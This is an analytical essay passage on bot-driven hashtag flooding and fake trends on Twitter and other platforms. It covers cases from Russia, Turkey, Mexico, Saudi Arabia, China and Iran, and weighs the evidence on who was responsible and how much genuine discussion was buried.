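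The study reports how much less spam the ranked view contained, but not how much spam was in either view, so a 53% reduction could leave a page mostly clean or still mostly spam. Twitter's filter also identified most of the accounts that the study counted as bots. If the ranking relied on similar signals, it would have appeared especially effective at removing those bots, while any bots that evaded both systems would have been counted as legitimate users.

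### Many quiet accounts or a few busy ones

An operator can produce the same number of posts with a few very active accounts or with many that each post occasionally. The Syrian and Russian floods were near opposite ends of this range.

| Accounts | Number | Average tweets per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bots on #Syria, April 2011 | 7 | about 620 |
| Syrian botnet, week 28 | 64 | about 820 |
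| Russian bots, December 2011 | 25,860 | 8.5 |
| Legitimate users of the Russian hashtags | 20,986 | 21 |

(The figure for the Syrian botnet comes from a median.)

The Russian bots were individually less active than the people they drowned out. Even at the peak, if all of them took part, each had to tweet only once every 14 minutes. A per-account tweet limit strict enough to stop them would have blocked many of the protesters first.

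A few busy accounts are easier to run, but they can't produce enough tweets to flood a large discussion. The seven accounts on #Syria together sent about three tweets a minute, which would be less than a quarter of the total on a tag with 10 genuine tweets a minute. If each account tweeted once every two minutes, an operator would need 184 accounts to reach the Russian rate of 92 tweets a minute on a single tag.

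Busy accounts are also easy to spot and remove. Twitter ended the 2011 flood on #Syria by hiding seven accounts from the results. By contrast, removing seven of the Russian accounts would have reduced the flood by less than 0.03%. A quiet account may look ordinary until somebody compares it with the others. But an operator with thousands of accounts usually has to get them in bulk, which leaves the shared registration patterns that Thomas and colleagues used to find them.

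### How operators fake a trend

Operators can also use large numbers of accounts to put a hashtag on the trending list. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that began in Turkey in 2015 and was common there by 2017. Many accounts each tweet the same keyword once, all within a few minutes, and then delete their tweets, usually within 10 minutes. Twitter updated its list of trends every five minutes but didn't check whether the tweets it had counted still existed, so a keyword could trend after all the tweets that put it there had been deleted.

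The tweets consisted of random dictionary words and the keyword. One, which the researchers found repeatedly, translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Such tweets passed the spam filter, and hardly any readers saw them. In 71% of the cases that the researchers could time, the operators had deleted every tweet before the keyword trended. A client who had paid for the trend could then be the first to post on an almost empty page.

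Unlike a flooding bot's posts, which have to stay on the page, these posts only have to last long enough for Twitter to count them. "Astroturfing" has an unusual meaning here, because the accounts create false popularity without presenting any argument to readers.

To see how the operators worked, Elmas and colleagues signed an account up to a free-follower scheme that stole passwords. The account then sent and deleted 563 tweets in six months. Using a 1% sample of all tweets, they identified 108,682 accounts that were used to create fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, and more than 19,000 keywords they promoted. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47% of the trends that reached Turkey's top five on an average day, and 68% four days before the rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election. They also made up about a fifth of the trends that reached the worldwide top 10.

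The fake trends typically reached the trends list about five minutes after the tweets that promoted them, while other trends took a median of 63 minutes. They stayed for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered the top 10. The researchers estimated that 95% of attempts succeeded, but that figure is probably too high, since an attack that used few accounts would have been hard to find in a 1% sample.

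Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Of the 1,031 that Elmas and colleagues examined, 304 looked abandoned and 157 only retweeted, but 486 had recent, original tweets and conversations that appeared human. They suspected that hackers had partial control of most of these, and confirmed it with all 13 owners they contacted. Some owners hadn't noticed because the tweets disappeared so fast, and others knew but didn't think it was worth acting on.

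The operators seem to have been selling fake trends as a service. Gambling sites were among the biggest customers, and one group of accounts promoted 80 slogans each for Turkey's ruling party and the main opposition. So a fake trend's political message is poor evidence of the bot operator's own politics.

Trends can also be faked with fewer accounts. Yu (2013) found that most trends on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, came from a small percentage of fraudulent accounts that continually retweeted the same posts. In Turkey, by contrast, each account tweeted a keyword only once per attack, so each attack needed many accounts.

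### How operators replace suspended accounts

The Turkish case also shows how an operator can keep going after mass suspensions. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) extended the list to about 212,000 accounts. Twitter had removed or disabled them in bulk six or seven times since June 2018 (the paper gives both numbers), but new groups of accounts soon replaced them.

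Most of the replacement accounts were old. Among accounts that still existed in February 2023, 65% first joined an attack more than a year after they were created, and only 14% did so within three months. Accounts created in 2020 mainly became active in February 2021, November 2021 or June 2022, around Twitter's purges. Elmas concluded that the operators kept accounts in reserve or bought them from someone who did. Old accounts may also have been more useful because Twitter's filters were probably less strict with them than with new ones.

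About 40% of accounts had disappeared whether they attacked once or often, which suggests that Twitter was removing accounts in groups at particular times and paying little attention to how active each one was. Many accounts also looked unused, since 87% joined an attack at least a month after the last tweet still visible on their profile. A researcher who examined those profiles afterwards would have found nothing to connect them with the trend.

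### How a flood can push a hashtag off the trending list

Mexican activists repeatedly reported that their hashtags stopped trending after bots flooded them. This is surprising because a flood increases the number of posts, which should, if anything, help a hashtag trend. There are three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation for a hashtag dropping off the trending list is that other tags took its place. In February 2015, #Acapulco was trending after police attacked protesting teachers in the city. Gallagher told Vice that bots then promoted #SoyAmanteDe ("I'm a lover of") and #DondeFirmoPara ("Where do I sign for"), and #Acapulco fell to tenth place and then off the list. An operator can do this without posting under the target hashtag. The Turkish figures show that bots can fill much of a trending list, so this explanation is credible, though the evidence for the Acapulco case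 is mostly circumstantial.

Alternatively, the spam might cause the platform to remove the hashtag from its trending list. First Draft's *Sockpuppets and spambots* says that mass spam triggers Twitter's defences and gets the hashtag removed, though it is hard to say who was behind the Mexican attacks. Remezcla's *Was the #YaMeCansé Hashtag Hijacked By EPN Twitter Bots?* says that nobody could verify this explanation without knowing how Twitter's algorithm worked. X has since published an outline of its system, which gives each trend a "health score" and filters out unhealthy ones. Spam could plausibly lower that score, but the outline doesn't explain how X calculates it. People can still search for a hashtag after X removes it from the list.

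The third explanation is that the flood makes the topic look old. In a 2010 post about why #wikileaks wasn't trending, Twitter said its list showed topics people were discussing "more right now than they were previously". Suppose genuine posts on a hashtag double from 600 in one hour to 1,200 in the next. If bots add 6,000 posts in the first hour and then stop, the total still falls from 6,600 to 1,200, and the topic appears to be dying. These numbers are invented and Twitter's actual formula was more complicated, but Gallagher had something like this in mind when describing how bots were "gaming the novelty index".

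The second and third explanations need different kinds of bots. The platform must recognise posts as spam for them to make a hashtag look unhealthy, but it must count them as genuine for them to distort the comparison with earlier hours. X's filter against accounts it doesn't find credible should now prevent that distortion, unless the bots get past it. Hashtags also stop trending when interest levels off, so one that stops trending after a flood might have done so anyway.

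A hashtag that loses its place on the trending list may lose fewer posts than activists fear. Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, studied 418 hashtags that the Turkish bots had promoted and 75 from India, where volunteers for the BJP, the governing party, had pasted prewritten tweets at agreed times. They excluded the campaigns' own tweets and separated people who had probably seen the hashtag through someone they followed from those who had probably found it on the trending list. Trending increased the number of new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute.

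In the earlier example, losing one of the 10 genuine tweets a minute would reduce the genuine share during the flood from 9.8% to 8.9%, which no reader would notice. The loss of readers could matter more. Schlessinger and colleagues found that the trending list showed hashtags to people who wouldn't have seen them through the accounts they followed, and their figures leave out people who clicked on a trend but only read. A real protest may also gain more from trending than the gambling advertisements and party slogans in their data did.

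## Floods recorded in other countries and on other platforms

Most people who studied floods after the Russian attack of 2011 had only the tweets they could collect from outside, not Twitter's own records. They could usually describe what filled a hashtag, but not how much of it readers saw, and they rarely established who was responsible.

### Mexico: #YaMeCanse and #Tanhuato

The spam that drove Mexican protesters from #YaMeCanse to numbered versions of the hashtag in 2014 was crude. A typical tweet contained the hashtag and a few stray commas, semicolons or angle brackets, according to a Wired article reposted by Borderland Beat (2015), a blog about Mexico's drug war. The accounts lacked followers and kept tweeting variations of the same thing.

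Nobody has published a count of these tweets, and even the size of the whole discussion is uncertain. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues report just over 2 million tweets in the first month, while Remezcla reported more than 4 million mentions in the 26 days that the hashtag trended.

Suárez-Serrato and colleagues did estimate how many of the accounts were bots. They applied BotOrNot, a program that scores how much an account resembles known bots, to 28,159 accounts that had used one of the first five hashtags. Judging by the timing of their tweets, 4% to 5% were likely bots. The researchers called this a lower bound, because Twitter had already deleted another 10% to 14% of the accounts. If all the deleted accounts were bots, the total would be about 18%.

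The sample may also have missed the worst of the flood. Activists had collected the tweets for limited periods, and the data for #YaMeCanse cover only 26 to 30 November, just before #YaMeCanse2 came into heavy use. The researchers wanted to test whether more bot activity made people lose track of the conversation, but left that for later work.

Activists called the accounts "Peñabots", after President Enrique Peña Nieto. Erin Gallagher put their number at more than 75,000. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that they also filled #SobrinaEPN, a hashtag about the president's niece getting a well-paid job at the state oil company. The choice of targets suggests a motive, but neither Gallagher nor Suárez-Serrato and colleagues traced the accounts to the government, a party or a contractor.

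A later Mexican case shows why counting bots is a poor way to find a flood. In August 2016, Mexico's human rights commission reported that security forces had arbitrarily executed at least 22 people at a ranch in Tanhuato. Velázquez, Yazdani and Suárez-Serrato (*Socialbots Supporting Human Rights*, 2017) collected 20,854 tweets with #Tanhuato. BotOrNot gave high bot scores to 1,777 of the 9,730 accounts, or 18%, and bots sent about a fifth of the tweets. But most of these bots helped people find the report, and people retweeted them 1,450 times. The most retweeted bots belonged mainly to news organisations, which often automate their accounts.

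### Saudi Arabia: the Khashoggi hashtags

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in their country's consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. In the weeks after the murder, pro-Saudi accounts seem to have relied more on promoting rival hashtags than on posting irrelevant material under #JamalKhashoggi. The best evidence of such material comes from a year later.

Marc Owen Jones, a researcher who studies bots in the Gulf, told CNN (2018) that these accounts started "patriotic or banal hashtags" to replace critical ones. Gallagher had described the same tactic in Acapulco. One Arabic hashtag, meaning "unfollow enemies of the nation", appeared more than 100,000 times on 16 and 17 October. Ben Nimmo of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that 96.3% of these uses were retweets.

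In Jadaliyya's *Here's How Saudi Silences Those Who Discuss the Khashoggi Affair Online*, Jones reported that Khashoggi's name trended six times in Saudi Arabia that October and 164 times in Qatar. Jones thought bots were one likely reason for the difference and fear another, since the authorities had reminded Saudis that spreading rumours could mean five years in prison. The trend counts don't distinguish the effect of bots from that of fear.

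*Framing a murder* (2020) analysed almost 2.4 million tweets from the main Arabic hashtag, posted by nearly 370,000 accounts. Just 281 accounts drove 80% of the discourse. They fell into distinct camps for and against Saudi Arabia's regional agenda, so the bots had not silenced the critics.

Al-Bab's *Pro-Saudi bots spam the Khashoggi hashtag on Twitter* (2019) reports that on the first anniversary of Jamal Khashoggi's murder, #JamalKhashoggi contained multiple videos of an Australian land surveyor called Andy explaining how much he enjoyed working for Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Other videos showed four more employees who were happy there, or praised the kingdom's technology. This was close to smoke screening, because the videos were about Saudi Arabia but had nothing to do with the murder.

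Jones checked when 2,160 accounts using the English and Arabic hashtags had joined Twitter. Of these, 933 joined in March 2015 alone. Only 156 joined in the five years between April 2008 and July 2013, or two or three a month. Such a spike is hard to explain unless somebody registered the accounts in bulk. But Jones counted accounts, and nobody reported what share of the tweets were about Aramco.

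Jones attributed the flood to a network that promoted Saudi 24, a satellite television channel. In Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's bot army flourishes as Twitter fails to tame the beast*, Jones estimated that the network had up to 3,700 accounts and sent upwards of 2,500 tweets a day, which is fewer than two a minute for the whole network, on all topics. That volume would have made little difference to the discussion in October 2018, but the hashtag was presumably much quieter a year later. The profiles often used photographs of real people, so whoever ran these flooding bots also made some effort to make them look human.

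Al-Bab's *How Twitter robots spam critics of Saudi Arabia* (2016) described earlier floods by the same network, in which several thousand accounts swamped hashtags with identical tweets, many linking to unrelated videos. Twitter suspended 1,800 accounts after complaints, but Jones says the suspensions did little to disrupt the network.

It's not clear who ordered the flood, though the source of the videos is fairly clear. Twitter said it had no evidence of government backing for the accounts suspended in 2018, and Nimmo thought some of the bots looked "rented for the occasion".

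Twitter named an operator in December 2019, when it removed 88,000 accounts managed by Smaat, a Saudi marketing company, and linked thousands of them to a state-backed operation. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* reports that one of Smaat's founders had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on critics of the Saudi government. According to Fortune's *Twitter Suspends 90,000 Accounts Used to Spread Saudi Spam* (2019), the messages targeted discussion of Khashoggi's murder, among other subjects. However, Twitter described the accounts as liking, retweeting and replying in bulk to boost pro-Saudi messages. That is mainly amplification, so the firmest attribution in the Saudi cases doesn't establish who filled the hashtag with Aramco videos.

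### China: #GenocideGames

Before the Beijing Winter Olympics of February 2022, human rights campaigners used #GenocideGames to draw attention to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub found that largely automated accounts had been flooding the hashtag since late October. Their results appeared in The Wall Street Journal's *Pro-China Twitter Accounts Flood Hashtag Critical of Beijing Winter Olympics* (2022).

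Linvill and Warren counted more than 132,000 tweets with the hashtag between 20 October and 20 January. About 67% were no longer viewable when they checked. Of the accounts that used the hashtag, 70% had no followers, and one in ten used it in their first tweet, which suggests that somebody created those accounts to promote it. The newspaper found that many of the accounts had names such as Erin Lockett and Isaac Churchill and often retweeted posts about romance or American football.

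The hashtag received an average of one tweet a minute. If every vanished tweet was part of the flood and every surviving one was genuine, these figures give two flood tweets for each genuine one. A reader looking at the newest 15 tweets would then have found about five genuine ones, each visible for 15 minutes. This is much milder than the Russian attack at its peak. The estimate is rough, though. The flood may have been heavier in short bursts, and both assumptions are doubtful, since people delete genuine tweets and some of the spam probably survived.

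Linvill and Warren suggested a second possible aim: to get Twitter's spam systems to remove the campaigners' tweets along with the junk.

The attribution is firmer here than in Mexico. A Twitter spokeswoman said the tweets came from a network of China-backed accounts that the company had first identified in December, though outsiders could not verify the link to the state. Linvill argued that China had a motive because the hashtag combined two subjects on which Chinese propaganda was very active. Chinese officials did not respond to the newspaper.

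The Oxford Internet Institute discussed the case under the heading "hashtag astroturfing", but retweets about football don't fake support for anything.

### Bot counts and floods

Abrahams and Leber (2021), in *Electronic Armies or Cyber Knights?*, checked 279 trending hashtags from the Middle East and North Africa between October 2019 and January 2020. On average, only 5% to 9% of the users on a hashtag were plausibly bots, and they thought even this was probably a substantial overestimate. Saudi Arabia's strong reputation for bots may lead people to overestimate how common they are.

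In February 2021, a US intelligence report said that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had ordered Khashoggi's killing. Leber and Abrahams (2021) followed up with *Saudi Twitter blew up with support for the crown prince*, which examined the largest hashtag defending him. At most 4% of its quarter of a million participants belonged to coordinated networks, while just over 1% of users, mostly prominent government supporters, received 80% of the retweets.

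The table compares these results with the ones from Mexico and Jones's sample.

| Hashtags | Accounts that looked like bots | Junk reported under the hashtag? |
|---|---|---|
| First five #YaMeCanse tags, 2014 | 4–5%, plus 10–14% deleted | Yes |
| #Tanhuato, 2016 | 18% | No |
| #JamalKhashoggi, 2019 | 43% created in one month | Yes |
| 279 Middle Eastern hashtags, 2019–20 | 5–9% on average | Not examined |
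| #WeAreAllMohammedBinSalman, 2021 | 4% at most | No |

The methods differ too much for a strict ranking, but there's no sign that hashtags with more bots are the flooded ones. One reason is that these figures are shares of accounts, while a flood consists of posts. Seven accounts were enough to disrupt #Syria in 2011. A low average across hundreds of hashtags can also hide extreme cases. *It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Soltani and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jones that bots made up at least 71% of active accounts on some hashtags during the dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Abrahams and Leber also found a higher share of bots on smaller hashtags, which are the easiest to flood.

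### Iran: insults from real people

Kermani and colleagues studied how supporters of the Iranian government responded to #MahsaAmini, the hashtag of the protests that followed a young woman's death in morality police custody in September 2022. They identified 1,388 pro-government accounts and coded 6,170 of their tweets by hand.

Incivility was the most common tactic, at almost 40%. It included vulgarity, name-calling and describing the protests as riots. The second most common, at 23%, was a mixed group that the researchers call "supercharging messages", which consisted of praise for the country's leader, boasts about missiles, calls to recite a prayer and cheerful tweets about everyday life. Conspiracy theories and false information each accounted for 8.4%. About 84% of the accounts were probably not coordinated and only 4% were fake. The researchers concluded that automated accounts played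 a negligible part.

Their sample can't support that conclusion. They collected only tweets that received more than 1,000 likes in a day, which gave them 78,088 of the more than 202 million tweets with the Persian hashtag, or about one in 2,600. A flooding bot's posts hardly ever get 1,000 likes, so a million junk tweets could have been posted under #مهسا_امینی without one entering the data. Kermani and colleagues themselves noticed less popular accounts copying the same tweets over and over, apparently to overwhelm the discussion.

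The study is much better evidence about the tweets that many people liked. Real people, often using their own names, posted most of these. The researchers coded the purpose of the tweets and found that 58% were meant to redirect the debate rather than simply defend the government, for example by asking why protesters were silent about a terrorist attack in Kabul. Another 12% were meant to make the situation look normal or unpolitical. An insult that starts an argument can change the subject as effectively as a video about an oil company, and it also keeps the protesters busy.

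### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

A group can also take over a hashtag for its own purposes without burying the original posts. *The Drift of #MyBodyMyChoice Discourse on Twitter* (2022) describes how opponents of vaccination took up a women's rights slogan during the pandemic. Its other examples include #Februdairy, a dairy industry hashtag that users filled with complaints about the industry, and #Brazil2014, which the Islamic State used to bring football fans to its propaganda videos.

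Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying hashtag hijacking in the public opinion game*, found that such a takeover is sometimes zero-sum, meaning that the hijackers gain exactly as much attention as the original users lose. In other cases the total varied, so both sides could gain or lose at once. Replies and other interactions mixed competition with cooperation. They also found that social bots tended to start exchanges under hijacked hashtags and to respond to others under hashtags that nobody had hijacked.

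This is consistent with a newest-first view. Each of the first 15 places that a bot takes is lost to somebody else, but the number of people taking part isn't fixed. Critics who argue under #Februdairy may attract farmers who want to answer them, and then both sides post more. Junk such as stray commas gives people nothing to answer. So the result of Zhao and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that every hijacked hashtag silences its first users, but it's a weaker objection to the claim that floods of junk silence them.

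### Floods by people

China's government has long had a reputation for paying people to post on its behalf. Critics call them the "50c party", after the 50 cents they supposedly earn per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the government fabricated 448 million posts a year. Most of the posts cheered for China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the state. They avoided controversial issues and arguments with critics, although most observers had believed that the posters argued for the government's side. King and colleagues inferred that the aim was to distract people and change the subject.

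They also checked posts whose writers other users had openly accused of being paid, and the great majority of these did argue for the government. The accusers were apparently looking for the wrong kind of post, since people suspect a stranger who defends the government but not one who praises a revolutionary hero.

The Chinese posts were flooding in a looser sense than the Mexican ones, because they were spread across social media and did not have to fill one hashtag. Zhang and Sastry (2025), in *Censorship Chokepoints*, group flooding with other "attention honeypots", which draw people towards unrelated material without removing anything. They point out that people can use this method without controlling the platform. One of their examples is a group of 275 Spanish-language Twitter bots that produced more content than legitimate journalists did, with a peak when Russia invaded Ukraine.

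Fans of Korean pop music can post in large volumes without payment or software. According to *(Don't) Blame it on the Bots* (2025), by the network analysis company Graphika, they posted more than 6 billion tweets in 2019. Graphika warns that posting on this scale can look automated. It also reports that Botometer, the successor to BotOrNot, wrongly classed about half the members of the US Congress and 18% of Reuters journalists as bots. The Mexican estimates rely on an earlier version of the same program, so they may be either too high or too low.

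The best-known flood by fans is still the one that buried #whitelivesmatter in 2020, but there is much better data on #StopAsianHate, a hashtag that K-pop fans supported. *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025) found that fans made up more than a quarter of the users who posted in English and more than half of those who posted in other languages. They kept the hashtag going for over a year and a half, longer than any other group. Fans can use the same habits to flood a hashtag they dislike.

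In an Indonesian case, *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (2021) found tweets that attached activists' hashtags to unrelated matters, often along with the names of Korean bands. Some of the surrounding hashtags were random strings of four characters, such as "5cn2". These resemble the three-letter codes of the Syrian botnet and look software-generated. The band names are harder to attribute, since they could have come from fans or from an operator adding popular words.

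In these studies, "bot" can mean an account that is automated, fake or centrally commanded. Abrahams and Leber use it for any centrally commanded account, including those that people run by hand, so their 5% to 9% isn't an estimate of automation. It's safer to judge whether a hashtag was flooded by what filled it, and to call the accounts bots only if there is separate evidence of software, such as tweets at fixed intervals. By that standard, #YaMeCanse was certainly flooded, and the accounts were very probably bots. The most interesting thing about the 50c party is that people do the posting, and calling its members bots would hide that.

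### Evidence from other platforms

Nearly all the measured floods happened on Twitter. Even in 2025 and 2026, there is little evidence about other platforms, and most of it is not about floods.

| Platform | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Faked trends; paid posts across Chinese social media | How much of a hashtag's results was junk |
| TikTok | 2,333 hashtags about drug use, with videos that mostly matched them | Videos that TikTok's software didn't recommend |
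| Bluesky | A spam label that covers bots and coordinated posting | A separate count of floods |
| Instagram | An influence operation that also used X and Bluesky | Any measured flood of a hashtag |
| Facebook, YouTube, Telegram, Mastodon | Little beyond general reports of spam | A measured case of any kind |

*From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that hashtags on TikTok closely matched the videos they were attached to, and that most of the material was about recovery and support. But the study looked at videos that TikTok's software had surfaced, so it would have missed thousands of irrelevant uploads if the software had ignored them. Such a flood would also have failed, because TikTok's users would not have seen it either.

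*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that moderators on Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, use one spam label for everything from bot-like activity and selling to coordinated inauthentic posting. So these behaviours exist there, but the label doesn't show whether they made any discussion unreadable. In 2026 the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson reported on an influence operation linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that used X, Instagram and Bluesky, though such an operation may not involve flooding.

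### Platform design or access to data

Twitter's open hashtags and newest-first view make flooding easy. On Telegram, people mostly read channels they chose to join, and outsiders can't flood a channel where only the owner can post. YouTube and TikTok rely heavily on ranking, which should hide much of a flood that nobody watches. The Russian search records support this, since ranking removed about half of the bots' tweets.

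But researchers also studied Twitter because they could get its data. Abrahams and Leber chose it partly because its data were "readily available", unlike those of Snapchat or private WhatsApp groups. They could download tweets for free for about 10 days after people posted them. Kermani and colleagues used a free service for academics in 2022. X ended this free access in 2023. Most of the well-measured cases on the platform date from before then, probably because researchers lost free access to the data rather than because operators lost interest in flooding.

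Bluesky is the best place to tell the two explanations apart, because it has public hashtags, a newest-first search and open data. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) logged more than a billion posts and 6 billion likes in about five and a half months, but it examined political topics and polarisation and wasn't designed to find floods. If access to data were the only obstacle to finding floods, somebody should have found them on Bluesky by now, provided that they happen there and somebody has looked. An operator also needs a discussion worth disrupting, and earlier floods targeted protesters, journalists and officials who were on Twitter.

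Twitter's design probably explains why it had so many floods, and access to data probably explains why researchers know much more about them than about what has happened since. The explanation about access is easier to test. Someone with Bluesky's public data could pick the hashtags of a few contested protests, read what appeared under them minute by minute and count how much of it was about the protest.

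## Chinese-language spam on X and the question of intent

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many blamed China's zero-COVID policy for keeping residents from escaping, and protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing, Guangzhou and other cities. China blocks Twitter, but people there can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. That weekend, people who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of these cities found page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling.

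Nobody seriously disputes that the spam buried news of the protests, but people still disagreed in 2026 about whether the Chinese government intended it to.

### Why it looked like a state attack

The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* (2022) reported that researchers thought the spam was meant to reduce the flow of news. Early on Sunday 27 November, accounts that had been dormant for months or years began posting links to escort services alongside city names. Late that day, one China expert saw "fifty percent porn, 50 percent protests" at the top of the results and only porn further down. A former Twitter employee said accounts with suspected government connections had used escort ads before, but only to discredit particular people by naming them in the ads.

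Fung was more cautious in *Twitter searches for China protests bombarded by spam and porn*, a report for CNN, writing that some researchers thought "at first glance" that the spam looked like a deliberate attempt by the government or its allies. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* cites an analysis in which suspected spam accounts at one point made up more than 95% of search results for "Beijing" in Chinese, sorted newest first. If that figure refers to posts, the results included at least 19 posts from suspected spam accounts for every post from another account.

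The flood affected only searches in Chinese. According to Futurism, New York Times reporters who searched for "Beijing" in English found tweets from real users, while the same search in Chinese characters produced porn and gambling spam. This pattern is equally consistent with a censor trying to keep news from Chinese readers and an advertiser looking for Chinese customers.

NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* tried to measure the surge by counting accounts that tweeted more than 72 times a day and mentioned Beijing, Shanghai or Guangzhou. It found over 3,500 in the last ten days of November. The number peaked on 28 November and returned to its earlier level as December began. But accounts that repeatedly posted escort advertisements were already the largest group in the search results before the fire, and even before Elon Musk bought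 Twitter in late October and cut its moderation staff.

Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) suggested that someone might have prepared the accounts for possible unrest around the Communist Party's congress that October. This is possible, since most accounts in the escort group dated from September and October. But this explanation makes the theory of a state attack hard to test, because spam before the protests and spam during them would both count as evidence for it.

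Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who had studied the #GenocideGames flood, doubted that the state was behind this one. They told NPR that the government would be more likely to target the places where protests happened than a whole city such as Shanghai. The Chinese operations they knew of also promoted the government's views, which escort advertisements don't. Ray Serrato, who used to work on safety at Twitter, found similar advertisements under the names of cities outside China. When a Semafor reporter contacted one of the advertised accounts, whoever replied asked where in Beijing the client was.

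### Why spam always seems to be rising

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory thought that much of the surge was an illusion. Thiel's reply, *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* (Stanford FSI, December 2022), starts from the fact that a search of past tweets finds only those that still exist. Moderators may need several days to notice a kind of spam, write a rule against it and remove it, usually in batches. By the time anyone searches, most of last week's spam is therefore gone, while yesterday's is still there.

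If people post g genuine tweets on a given day, spammers post s, and a share r of that day's spam survives until the search, the search finds

g + s × r

tweets for that day. The value of r is close to 1 for the latest day and falls as tweets get older. Suppose that spammers post exactly 50,000 tweets every day and Twitter removes a fifth of the remaining spam each day. (These numbers are invented.) A search at the end of the week would find:

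| Days before the search | Spam posted | Spam still there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50,000 | 10,500 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 16,400 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 25,600 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Spam appears to have risen almost fivefold in a week, although the spammers kept posting at the same rate. Anyone who repeats the search a week later will find the same rise shifted forward by a week, with little spam on the days that first seemed to have the most.

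Thiel adds a psychological reason, which is that most people who noticed the spam had never searched for Chinese cities on Twitter before and so didn't know how much was normal.

### Thiel's repeated searches

Thiel searched for tweets containing the Chinese name of any of 39 cities: China's 31 provincial capitals, Hong Kong, Macau and six other large cities such as Shenzhen and Qingdao. Thiel then repeated the search for different periods and on different dates to see whether the surge would move or shrink.

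| Search began | Tweets from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 21–29 November | Sharp rise on 27 and 28 November, the vast majority of it spam |
| 30 November | 15–30 November | Plenty of spam before the fire, with a lull from 21 to 26 November; the peak on the 28th already much lower |
| 4 December | 29 November–4 December | A new surge in the latest two days, far above the November peaks |
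| 8 December | 23–28 November | The peak of 70,000 on the 28th cut almost in half; the one on the 27th slightly lower |

The search of 4 December is the strongest evidence against a state attack. Its latest tweets were about as recent as those of 27 and 28 November had been when Thiel first searched, so moderators had had roughly the same time to remove spam from both sets. The tweets from early December, when the protests had largely died down, still included much more spam than those from the height of the protests. A government trying to hide the protests should have had less reason to post spam by then.

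Thiel thought the December rise could reflect more spam, worse filtering or both. The men's football World Cup, which ran from 20 November to 18 December that year, may also have contributed, since it gave betting advertisers a reason to post more.

The search of 8 December is easier to misread. Its peak was smaller because tweets had disappeared, but people looking for the protests on 28 November had to scroll past those tweets. The lower, corrected curve is a better guide to the genuine discussion. Thiel found that the spam campaigns didn't retweet, so retweets were mostly legitimate, and the corrected curve followed them closely. The curve and the retweets both rose on 27 November, at the height of the protests.

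Thiel also grouped tweets with similar wording and found many separate spam campaigns, some new and some long-standing. The timing also differed by city. Spam about Suzhou peaked on 22 November, two days before the fire, and again on the 28th, while tweets about Lanzhou peaked from 26 to 28 November and then fell sharply. This looks more like the work of many advertisers than of one censor, though a single operator rotating through a list of cities could also produce these differences in timing.

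Thiel called the age of the accounts, which had impressed many observers, a red herring. Spammers constantly create accounts to replace those the platform suspends, and they also use dormant ones. The Turkish trend sellers showed that an operator can keep old accounts in reserve without a government behind it.

### What the searches leave open

Nobody made a comparable search before the fire. The tweets of 15 November were two weeks old when Thiel first looked at them, so Twitter had had time to remove much of the spam. His search probably undercounted it, which supports the claim that spam was already common. But without the true amount for 15 November, we can't tell from the searches whether spam rose on 27 and 28 November, or by how much.

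NPR's count suggests some increase. Late moderation makes the most recent days look worst, so it doesn't easily explain why the number of busy accounts fell again at the end of the month. NPR counted very active accounts in three cities and Thiel counted all tweets in 39, so both could be right. Some accounts may have posted more for a few days in late November, on top of spam that was heavy before the protests and heavier after them.

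Thiel's weakest argument is that a government trying to drown out dissent would have targeted the protesters' own hashtags, such as #A4Revolution (after the blank sheets of A4 paper they held up), instead of city names. Thiel searched for these tags and slogans and found only 48,603 tweets between 22 November and 1 December. But Thiel made that search on 16 December, more than two weeks after most of the tweets, and by Thiel's own reasoning any spam might have disappeared by then. City names were also a sensible target, because someone who has only heard that something is happening in Shanghai will search for "Shanghai" and probably won't know the hashtag yet.

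Thiel expected to find spammers using whatever hashtags were popular, but didn't find strong evidence of that. The spammers seem to have kept posting their usual city names, which people searched for because of the protests. If so, the spammers weren't even taking advantage of the protests.

The spam also appeared in Twitter's ranked view, which Thiel found curious. In the Russian flood of 2011, the ranked view returned about half as many bot tweets as the newest-first view. Thiel thought staff cuts at Twitter had probably made the spam harder to control. To outsiders, a platform's failure to keep up with spam can look like an attack on it.

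### The account market in 2024

The spam didn't go away. The novelist Murong Xuecun compared Chinese-language Twitter in 2023 to "a bus full of political dissidents pulled up to a red-light district". By then, sexual advertisements had also spread to the replies under popular posts, because X prioritized replies from accounts that paid for verification.

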